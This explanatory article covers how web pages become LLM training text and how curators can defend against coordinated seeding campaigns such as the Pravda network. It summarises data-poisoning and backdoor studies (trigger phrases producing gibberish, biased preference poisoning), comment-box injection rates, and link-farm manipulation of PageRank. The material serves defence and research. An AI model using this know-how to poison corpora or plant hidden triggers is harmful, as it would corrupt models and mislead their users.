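# Defending language-model training data against coordinated seeding campaigns

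## Seeding campaigns and how web pages become training text

A large language model learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large body of text, called its pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the public web. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has grown through periodic crawls since 2007. They then turn the archived pages into a corpus through a curation pipeline, which includes text extraction, filtering, deduplication, quality scoring and mixing.

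Anyone can try to get text into a training corpus by publishing a web page. A seeding campaign is an organised effort to publish text in bulk so that it enters future training corpora and changes how models behave. Whoever runs one is a seeder. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a large set of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media in dozens of languages.

Developers have reason to care because people ask chatbots about the news, and models repeat claims absorbed in training without giving a source. Text about AI itself raises a less obvious concern. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that extra training documents about well-behaved AIs led a model to make better choices in tests, so people who write a lot about AI may gain some influence over how models behave.

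### One page's way through the pipeline

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues complain in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) that many developers treat their curation as a trade secret. Two pipelines are open enough to follow step by step. One produced the FineWeb dataset, which the AI company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The other produced Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its Olmo 3 models and documents in *Olmo 3* (2025).

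In February 2026, more than twenty Pravda-linked sites claimed without evidence that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had held a call with the Belgian prime minister, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). A page from one of these sites can serve as an example of how web pages become training text. It is too recent for Dolma 3, whose crawls end in December 2024, but the same steps would apply to it.

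A crawler has to capture a page's text before it can become training data. Common Crawl's bot fetches raw HTML and does not run JavaScript, so when a site loads its articles by script, the archive stores the page without the article text. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that recirculates state media, lost most of its reach into training data for this reason, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*. Pravda's pages do not have this problem, and the same audit found growing numbers of them in Common Crawl.

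Next, text-extraction software removes the menus, adverts, logo, layout, "about us" link and other page elements, and keeps the main text. Dolma 3 uses Resiliparse for this, and FineWeb uses trafilatura. Our article is reduced to a few hundred words and a web address.

Dolma 3 then applies rules that drop addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that are too short or too long, documents with too many symbols or too few letters, documents that repeat themselves, and documents with common spam phrases. A small classifier then identifies each document's language, and Dolma 3 keeps only the English ones. (FineWeb keeps a page if the classifier gives English a score of at least 0.65.) These steps make the largest cut in the pipeline, from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. A well-formatted English news article passes all of them unless its site is on the blocklist. The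 French and German versions are dropped here but could still enter multilingual corpora, where DFRLab expects propaganda to carry more weight because there is less other text.

Deduplication does more damage to a campaign. Dolma 3 first removes exact copies, which takes the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. It then removes near-duplicates with MinHash, a technique that estimates how much wording two documents share without comparing them word by word. FineWeb's version cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 hashes from them, in 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if any whole group agrees. If they share a fraction s of their five-word runs, that happens with probability

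1 − (1 − s^8)^14

which is about 77% at s = 0.75 and about 5% at s = 0.5. So twenty word-for-word copies of the Zelenskyy story shrink to one, while a version in fresh wording counts as a new document.

Dolma 3 keeps the most recently crawled copy in each cluster of duplicates, so the surviving copy may come from the seeder's site or from someone who innocently reposted the text. FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately, because deduplicating across all snapshots removed up to 90% of the oldest ones, and the text that remained was worse. A page that stays online can therefore reappear in many snapshots.

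The last deduplication pass over Dolma 3 removes passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the corpus, leaving 9.7 billion documents. Two more classifiers then label each document. One assigns it to one of 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology. The other, a small model, scores its quality by how closely it resembles text chosen as good. The good examples were mostly instruction data and chatbot conversations, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and the bad examples were ordinary web text. A high score therefore means roughly that a document reads like a helpful explanation, and fluent propaganda can read that way too.

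Mixing sets how much of each group of pages goes into the training data. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different blends, scored them on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, and used the results to choose a blend. Within each topic, they then sampled good pages more often than poor ones. One of their sampling curves drops the bottom 40% of a topic's pages and includes the top 5% seven times. The chosen blend leans heavily toward science and software, which leaves less room for political news and so happens to protect the corpus a little.

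About 3.15 billion web documents, roughly 1.2% of the initial number, made it into the final mix. A published text's inclusion probability is its chance of reaching that mix. Apart from the blocklist, every step filters pages by their wording, without checking whether Zelenskyy made the call or who owns the site.

### What makes it a campaign

The definition covers a campaign's aim, volume and organisation. The campaign aims to reach future models, and through them their users. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, liken this to ordinary propaganda, with crawlers as the "readers". The campaign produces far more text than the message would get from the people who hold it independently, and it is run by one actor or several acting together. The seeder need not own the websites, since Graf and colleagues study comments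 that an attacker leaves on other people's pages.

Commercial spam is high in volume and often organised, but its purpose is to get an immediate click or sale from a person. Search optimisation is meant to raise a page's place in search results. The newer practice of generative engine optimisation adapts pages so that AI systems draw on them more often. A firm that does this to influence next year's training run as well as this year's search results is running a small seeding campaign. Ordinary misinformation usually lacks organisation, so a thousand people who sincerely repeat a false cure without coordinating are not running a seeding campaign.

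A backdoor attack plants a behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the user's question, and it doesn't need a large volume of text. A seeder usually wants a message to appear in everyday answers to everyday questions. Both can reach the training data the same way, but a defense that looks for strange triggers will miss a seeding campaign made up of a million plain news stories.

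Curators cannot see a campaign's aim, but leaked documents sometimes reveal it. In 2026 journalists obtained files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian influence contractor. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites* describes a project in those files whose stated goal included influencing large language models. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Jewish World Review, a plan for Germany claimed 200,000 web pages and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. It is unclear what the planners meant by "training", and the plan was also a sales pitch, so its figures may be inflated. Still, the files describe the campaign's aim, volume and organisation, and no such documents exist for most campaigns.

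### Training is one route, live search is another

A chatbot can pick up a bad claim during training or from a web search it runs while answering. If the claim comes from a search, the operator can easily block the site, and the next answer will no longer draw on it. Nobody can delete a website from a finished model this way. DFRLab argues that only a full and very expensive retraining helps, but that is a little too strong, since Graf and colleagues found that ordinary later training weakened the preferences they had planted.

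Press coverage often confuses text that enters training data with text that a chatbot retrieves from search. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated Pravda's false narratives about a third of the time. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presents this as text entering training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) has a similar headline, but the NewsGuard sentence it quotes refers to "retrieved data", meaning search results. Auditors can't determine from a chatbot's answers alone whether a claim came from training data or search.

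Later studies have the same limit. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned outlet set up by the Wagner founder Yevgeny Prigozhin. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the outlet's claims and 52% rebutted them. It adds that the study calls planting text where live search will find it "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited Pravda in only two of 30 queries. Citations are evidence about search and provide almost no evidence about the weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model.

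### Three cases

The Pravda network should be the easy case. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as Portal Kombat, and DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. Estimates of its size vary by date and source. VIGINUM found over 190 sites. NewsGuard found about 150, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, or about 65 per site per day. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* gives a total of 5,089,708 articles by 8 August 2025. The sites pose as separate news outlets but publish almost no original material. NDR traced 80% of the German edition's sources to Telegram channels.

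The volume and organisation of the Pravda sites are beyond dispute, but their aim is an inference, though a good one. NDR concluded that the German articles are meant primarily for chatbots, and DFRLab calls the intent to shape language models "almost certain". The evidence is that few people read the sites and that their sitemaps make crawling easy. However, many honest publishers also have few readers and a good sitemap, and an operator chasing search rankings would build much the same thing. A curator who demanded proof of aim might therefore never act on Pravda.

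A company that issues press releases under its own name for journalists, with no thought of training data, is not running a seeding campaign, even if models memorize the releases. DFRLab got Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, to reproduce almost word for word a Chinese state broadcaster's release about a documentary on the Iraq war, along with phone numbers from small firms' announcements. Wire services copy releases across many sites, and this repetition led the model to memorize these texts, which is the effect a seeder wants. The releases would become a seeding campaign if the company started writing them for models to learn from, even if every word in them were true.

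A group of writers might worry that models learn bad behavior from gloomy stories about AI. They could publish thousands of hopeful ones under their own names and say on the front page that they want future models to read them. This would fit the definition better than Pravda does, because the writers admit their aim. But they deceive nobody, and a short story makes no false claim. A curator can use the definition to identify a seeding campaign, but would still have to decide whether to do anything about it.

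Which pages a curator should remove depends on what the curator objects to. A rule against deception removes Pravda's fake outlets and keeps the writers of hopeful stories. It also keeps RT, the Russian state broadcaster, when RT publishes falsehoods under its own name, unless the curator checks facts as well. A rule against organised publishing removes both Pravda and the writers, but also a health ministry that posts one leaflet in twelve languages. A rule based on effect requires someone to measure how the pages change a model and decide which changes are welcome. Tice and colleagues measured such effects, and each of their training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, for a fairly small model. A developer who keeps cheerful stories and drops gloomy ones because of their effects is seeding its own model, which may be a fine thing to do but is a different job from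 defense.

Organisation by a single actor seems the best reason to limit how much a source counts, since one actor's output should get one actor's weight, whatever it says. Removing a source needs further justification, and it is reasonable to require deception. A campaign's effect is most useful for deciding what to investigate first.

### What a curator can do about it

The toolkit behind Dolma 3's predecessor, *Dolma* (2024), groups curation into filtering and mixing. For a suspect source that leaves five options:

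- Keep the text, and sample it as its topic and quality score would have it.
- Remove it, by address or by content.
- Downweight it, which means keeping the source but sampling its text less often.
- Cap it, by setting a maximum amount of text that one source or group of sources may contribute.
- Label it, by attaching a note of where the text came from so that the model can learn who makes the claim.

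The difference between downweighting and capping matters a lot against a seeder whose main resource is volume. If the seeder publishes N pages and the curator samples them at weight w, wN pages get into the training data, so publishing ten times as many pages still gets ten times as many in. Under a cap of C pages, no more than C get in, however many the seeder publishes.

One developer has documented removal in detail. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) built a model for 34 European languages and removed the Pravda domains and other sanctioned outlets by web address, which they describe as a legal obligation in the EU. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what was left, so they sorted the Russian text into 200 topic clusters and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, about 5% of the Russian documents. Because this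 filter selected by topic, it could also have deleted harmless documents, such as a family's memoir of the siege of Leningrad.

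## How much seeded text gets through, and how much it takes to change a model

Whether a filter as blunt as TildeOpen's is justified depends on how many of a campaign's pages reach the final corpus and how many it takes to change a model's behavior. Researchers have begun to measure both, mostly in separate experiments, and people often combine the results in ways the experiments don't support.

### From a comment box to the corpus

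Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It estimates the inclusion probability of text that an attacker places on somebody else's web page, by multiplying three chances:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a page lets an outsider add text. P(captured) is the chance that the added text is still there after crawling and extraction to plain text. P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the curation filters.

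They worked this out for user comments. In 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. To avoid spamming real websites, they took archived pages that already had comments and swapped in their own, which were questions with answers averaging 37.5 words in all. Dolma 3's extraction tool kept 71.9% of these. They then ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The heuristic rules passed 28.8% of pages, the English filter passed 40.4% of what remained, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained after that, which comes to 5.5%. So

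0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus therefore has to try about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

That figure counts pages, 96.6% of which have no comment section, so the attacker needs about 6,300 published comments. Other corrections make the attack harder. In a separate tally, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, about 23%, let people post without an account. The simulation also leaves out moderators and spam filters, and because it uses pages already in the archive, it assumes the crawler returns after the comment is posted.

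Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share of documents than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3. To reach 0.13%, though, someone would have to try to seed every page in the crawl, and each affected document would still be an ordinary page with a short comment at the bottom.

The filters did not look for false claims, and one test comment that passed every stage claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival barely improved. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a short comment has little effect on a page's score. Whole-page scoring also makes the filters a poor defense, so Graf and colleagues suggest that curators handle comments separately from a page's main text.

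A seeder with its own websites, such as Pravda, can publish whatever it likes there, so the first factor does not apply. Graf and colleagues did not estimate the other two factors for pages on such sites.

Ad text did not get through in a study by Graf and colleagues, who found no text ads in more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages. Almost 93% of the slots were empty, because ads load by script and Common Crawl does not run scripts. When they reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but the ads usually sat in frames served from other websites, and a crawler can't read the contents of these as part of the page. The little readable text was Google's own topic suggestions or stray code. The study excluded sponsored articles because publishers place those on the page themselves. The press releases that Llama memorized suggest that paid text of that kind can get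 through.

Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training, which defends fairly well against backdoors but poorly against propaganda. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger phrase meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning.

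### Where the number 250 comes from

The target of 250 pages comes from a study of backdoors, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In it, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) questioned the assumption in earlier work that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a small percentage is an enormous amount of text.

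They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), using about 20 tokens of text (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, in that order. The backdoor works if the model writes normally until it meets the trigger and produces gibberish afterwards. Souly and colleagues measured this effect with perplexity, which is high when each next token is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but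 with 100 the attack failed at every size.

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same 250 documents therefore made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet their effect was almost the same. This is likely because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The number of seeded examples also mattered more than their percentage when Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they planted triggers during fine-tuning.

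The models wrote normally whenever the trigger was absent, so this result doesn't show that seeded text can change a model's beliefs, though people often cite it that way. DFRLab writes that 250 documents can "compromise the answers of even very large (13B parameters) and highly capable models". But 13 billion parameters is small, and the Llama model in DFRLab's own audit has about 30 times as many.

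Beliefs may also be harder to plant than backdoors. The backdoor trigger hardly occurs in ordinary text, so the poisoned documents supplied nearly all the evidence about what should follow it. A false claim about Ukraine's president has to compete with everything else in the corpus about him, while one about an obscure laboratory in Armenia has much less to compete with and so may behave more like a backdoor.

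Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. It adds that attackers' main difficulty is getting any particular page into the corpus, rather than the number of documents they can insert. Someone who could guarantee one page "could always simply make the webpage bigger".

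HalfLife measures that difficulty, but its result is hard to combine with the 250-document figure. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment is perhaps 50 tokens. Neither team tested whether 250 comments would plant a backdoor.

### Changing what a model prefers

Graf and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to propaganda. They wrote questions and answers that favored one company over a rival (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna). They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with this material making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. They then tested the models on 20 held-out questions per pair of companies. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to the answer favoring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped.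 An unbiased model would favor the attacker's company about half the time.

Before any training as an assistant, the clean 1.3-billion-parameter model showed the measured behavior 52.5% of the time. Poisoning 0.001% of its training tokens raised that rate to 63.7%, a shift of 11.2 points. After instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations, the shift was only 2.3 points. Tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept under 15%.

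Even the remaining 2.3 points may be mostly noise, since clean models of different sizes differed from one another by up to five points after tuning. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels marking questions and answers, making the poison look more like ordinary prose, the largest model showed no shift after tuning even at the highest dose.

Graf and colleagues report each dose as a share of the training text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the shares convert into approximate counts:

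| Model size (parameters) | Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

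The 65-million and 709-million models shifted by about the same amount after training on about the same number of poisoned tokens, even though the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. So base models' preferences may depend on the number of poisoned tokens rather than their share, as backdoors do. This evidence is weak, because all the models are tiny and the corpus probably has no strong lean toward either Citroën or Renault for the poison to overcome.

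If the count is what matters, a seeder would need to get roughly 10,000 comments, or 520,000 tokens, into the training data. At HalfLife's inclusion probability, that would mean trying close to eight million pages, compared with 190,000 for the backdoor. The comments would shift a small base model by 11 points, and instruction tuning would then remove most of that shift.

### Text about AI

Tice and colleagues used far larger doses. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and for some models they added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, or about 1%. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures and fiction, and in each one an AI faced a dilemma and chose either the well-behaved or the badly behaved option. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 two-choice dilemmas of the same kind and counted how often they picked the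 bad option. For 2,671 of these, they had written matching documents, with about 2,800 per dilemma showing the good choice and about 2,800 showing the bad one. They wrote none for the other 1,503, so that they could test whether any effect would generalise.

They also added a smaller dose of 500 million tokens only in the last billion tokens of training. The table gives the share of bad choices in each case. The last column is for models that had been through post-training (the instruction tuning and preference training that follow pretraining) and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

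| Training data | Matched dilemmas | Held-back dilemmas | Matched dilemmas after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Bad AIs added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The fourth row shows the most important result. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, even though the removal flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. For this kind of influence, at least, a developer can do more by adding good text than by deleting bad text.

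Spreading 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples throughout training raised the rate of bad choices by only six points on the matched dilemmas and not at all on the others. After post-training, that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in later training. But adding less than a tenth as much material at the very end of training raised bad choices to 74%, and part of that effect survived post-training.

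This matters for defense because developers, unlike seeders, can choose when text appears in training. They should check sources most strictly for the text a model is trained on last.

Tice and colleagues tested classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and new stories about a virtuous non-human character. Both had far less effect than the dilemma documents, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve AI by publishing cheerful stories. Stories are mostly plot and scenery, while the dilemma documents closely resembled the test. That resemblance also slightly weakens the main result, although the improvement on held-out dilemmas suggests that the models learned something more general.

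A web campaign is unlikely to match these doses. The smaller one, 500 million tokens, is about a thousand times the amount that moved Graf and colleagues' largest model by 11 points, and it went directly into the training data without having to pass a crawler or a filter. Each model was trained only once, and choosing between two options on paper is very different from acting in the world. The experiment shows that text about AI can shape a model's choices, but it gives little evidence about whether outsiders could supply enough of it.

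### A real campaign in a real archive

DFRLab's audit, published in April 2026, is the best evidence about an actual campaign. Common Crawl held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. If those pages were kept at the same rate as the average document in Dolma 3, about 1.2% would reach the final mix, or some 480 pages. This is a crude estimate, since Pravda's pages could do better or worse than average, but it shows why the numbers alarm people. The estimate is above 250, but those 480 pages would carry hundreds of different stories, while the experiments that changed models repeated one message.

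DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorized known propaganda by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article almost word for word. The article promoted the Kremlin's false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times during 2023.

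The same test failed for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from its outlet Reliable Russian News. DFRLab rightly concludes that archived pages do not necessarily end up in the training data, since Meta applies its own filtering and deduplication. But Llama may still have been trained on some of these pages without being able to reproduce them, because models mainly reproduce text that appears many times in their training data.

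The propaganda Llama did reproduce, the RT article and the Chinese state broadcaster's press release, came from broadcasters that publish under their own names. Reproducing an article when given its first sentence does not mean that a model treats the article's claims as true, or that it would repeat them when a user asks about Ukraine.

DFRLab also predicts that Pravda's growing presence "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit does not test this prediction, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of Pravda's text existed. DFRLab acknowledges that it could not check whether Llama had memorized Pravda's text. The prediction looks most plausible for claims that hardly anyone else writes about, and for languages with little text. "Almost certainly" is much too strong for the main facts of the war,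 which thousands of other sources cover.

### Do these campaigns work?

The main sceptics are Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* ("LLM grooming" is a common name for seeding campaigns aimed at language models). In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from the NewsGuard report that had found chatbots repeating Pravda's narratives a third of the time. Three concerned broad claims that the press had widely debunked. The other five closely followed claims found only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. They put each question to four separate instances of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers.

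Only 21 chatbot answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, but just four of those used the site to support the claim. Of the other 30, only one plainly identified the Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented Pravda's version as one among conflicting reports.

Alyukov and colleagues think NewsGuard's figure is inflated. They say NewsGuard used obscure questions, did not publish its full set of prompts, and counted answers that warned the user about the claim. Their own result also depends on the choice of questions, since none of the 34 citations came in reply to a broad one. They attribute this to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so that a search turns up whatever else is there. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda would show up across all kinds of questions.

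That last step is doubtful. Seeding will probably work first in data voids, where a planted article has the least to compete with. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda does not seem to aim at voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. But an operator that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them.

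The chatbots' false answers are harder to explain than their citations. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 and never cited a Pravda site. It may have drawn them from its training or from other websites, or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues cannot rule out invention, but they doubt it because different chatbots made the same mistakes. The chatbots could search the web, so the study is weak evidence about training data in either direction. It is also small, since its 416 answers come from 13 questions.

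Sceptics have a stronger case when they say that seeders exaggerate their influence. John Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who makes Kremlin propaganda in Moscow, has claimed that his websites "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence". Alena Radina, a media researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, quotes him in a sceptical commentary (UTS, 2025). She put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots dismissed the claims in them as false, though she admits this evidence is anecdotal. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets, so a seeder's own account of its success is very weak evidence.

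A better test would use two models that differ only in whether their training data included Pravda's pages. Researchers would question both without web search, before and after instruction tuning, about claims that only Pravda had made and about widely covered claims. Graf et al. and Tice et al. have shown that such paired training runs are affordable for small models. They would cost too much for the largest models, and for nearly every experiment described here, it is still unknown whether results from small models carry over to large ones.

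## Scoring a website's reputation from links and ratings

Curators won't run paired training experiments on every suspicious website, so they need an easier way to decide how much to rely on each one. A page's wording is a poor guide because the seeder controls it. Source reputation is a score for a website based on evidence other than the page itself, such as links from other sites or ratings by journalists. Seeders can fake this evidence too, but some kinds are much harder to fake than others.

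### Four meanings of a good website

A person who calls a website good may mean that many sites link to it, or that it is well written, accurate, or honest about who runs it. A site can have any one of these qualities without the others.

A website can do well on one measure of reputation and badly on others. Some spam sites score well only on links. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, checked a sample of websites by hand and found that almost 20% of those in the second-highest of twenty bands of link score were spam. A fake newspaper that opened this morning can publish fluent articles about events that never happened before anybody links to it. A bogus sports site may copy correct football scores into bare tables and hide its owner behind an invented name. And a man may claim under his own name, in barely readable prose that nobody links to,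 that his herbal tea cures diabetes.

RT is well connected, fluently written and open about its name, which gives it three of the four qualities. It also published the false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine that Llama reproduced.

Link scores measure how well connected a site is, and quality classifiers measure how closely its text resembles text the developer likes. Expert raters judge a site's accuracy, and some also judge its transparency. A curator looking for seeding campaigns cares most about honesty, because deception is the best reason to remove a source. No automatic score measures honesty directly, so the curator has to use the other qualities as proxies.

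### Counting links

Common Crawl builds a graph from the links it finds, in which each host is a point and each link from one host to another is an arrow. In *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs*, Vaughan (2026) reports that the month's graph has 288.6 million hosts and 12.4 billion links, although the February crawl captured pages from only 45.5 million hosts. Many of the others are in the graph only because some page links to them.

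PageRank, which Google's founders devised for their search engine, gives a site a high score if other high-scoring sites link to it. Gyöngyi and colleagues write it as

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum runs over every site q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of sites that q links to, N is the number of sites in the graph, and α is usually 0.85. Each site therefore divides 85% of its score equally among the sites it links to, and every site also receives the same small amount regardless of its links. A computer applies the formula repeatedly until the ranking settles, which took about 20 rounds in the experiments.

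Harmonic centrality measures how near a host is to all the others:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from host y to host x. A host that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a host two links away adds 1/2, and a host with no path to x adds nothing.

Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, designed harmonic centrality to fix a problem with an older measure called closeness, which is 1 divided by the sum of the distances from all other hosts to the site being scored. If even one host has no path to the site, that sum is infinite and the score is zero. Such paths are often missing on the web. In Common Crawl's May to July 2026 graph, which merges the hosts under each registered domain, the largest group of domains that can all reach one another contains only a quarter of the 118 million domains. Leaving unreachable hosts out of the sum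 is worse, because a site with a single link, from a host that nobody links to, would score 1, while a site with a million such links would score one millionth.

Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* ranks hosts by harmonic centrality and shows PageRank for comparison. Ostendorff (2026), who works at Common Crawl, reports in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that the organisation also uses harmonic centrality to guide which hosts it crawls and how deeply. The links to a site therefore affect how likely its pages are to be included in the crawl, before any filtering.

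Boldi and Vigna argued that a sensible centrality measure should raise a host's score whenever the host gains a link. Of the measures they compared, only harmonic centrality met this condition and their two others. This property is useful for measuring importance but weakens a defense, because every fake link also raises the score. Changing the weights given to near and distant hosts does not help much. *Properties and Expressivity of Linear Geometric Centralities* (2025) proves that a score of this type rises with every new link exactly when its weights are never negative, never increase with distance, and are lower at two links away than at one. Nearly any reasonable weighting meets those conditions.

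How much a link raises a site's score depends on where it comes from. Suppose 30 million domains can each reach a popular forum in three links. They add 30 million × 1/3, or 10 million, to the forum's harmonic centrality. If a post on the forum links to an unknown site, the same domains can reach that site in four links and add 7.5 million to its score. One link that nobody vetted has given the site 75% of what the forum gets from those domains.

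The owner of a domain can create new host names for free. Each counts as a separate host in the host graph, but the domain graph merges them into one domain. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe thousands of host names for camera accessories that all led to one machine.

### Spreading trust from vetted sites

TrustRank, the method that Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, changes one term of PageRank:

t(p) = α × Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) × d(p)

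TrustRank gives a baseline score only to seed sites that a person has checked and found good, rather than to every site. (These seeds are unrelated to the seeders who run seeding campaigns.) With k good seeds, a site p's baseline score d(p) is 1/k if it is one of them and 0 otherwise. Trust then flows along links, shrinking by 15% at every step, and a site with many outgoing links passes only a little through each.

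The method relies on good sites seldom linking to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe two ways this fails. Spammers post links on unmoderated message boards, and some spammers publish useful material, such as copies of software manuals, to attract links that then benefit their spam.

A small web of 26 hosts shows how the scores differ. One host is a vetted site that links to four honest hosts. Another is the target, a new site that a seeder wants to promote. The remaining twenty are farm hosts that the seeder also owns. No host links to the farm hosts, and neither the target nor the honest hosts link to any host.

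Each farm host has only its free amount of PageRank, 0.15/26, or about 0.0058. When all twenty link to the target, each passes on 85% of that, and the target's score becomes 0.0058 × (1 + 20 × 0.85), or 0.104. That is 18 times its earlier score and about 15 times the score of an honest host. Under TrustRank the farm hosts have no trust to pass on, however many there are. The target's trust stays at zero until the vetted site links to it. Once it does, the vetted site divides the trust it passes on, 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275, among five hosts instead of four.

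| Situation | Target's PageRank | Target's harmonic centrality | Target's trust | Each honest host's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links to the target | 0.0058 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Twenty farm hosts link to it | 0.104 | 20 | 0 | 0.032 |
| The vetted site links to it too | 0.105 | 21 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

A single mistake by the vetted site puts the target level with the honest hosts, and takes some trust away from them.

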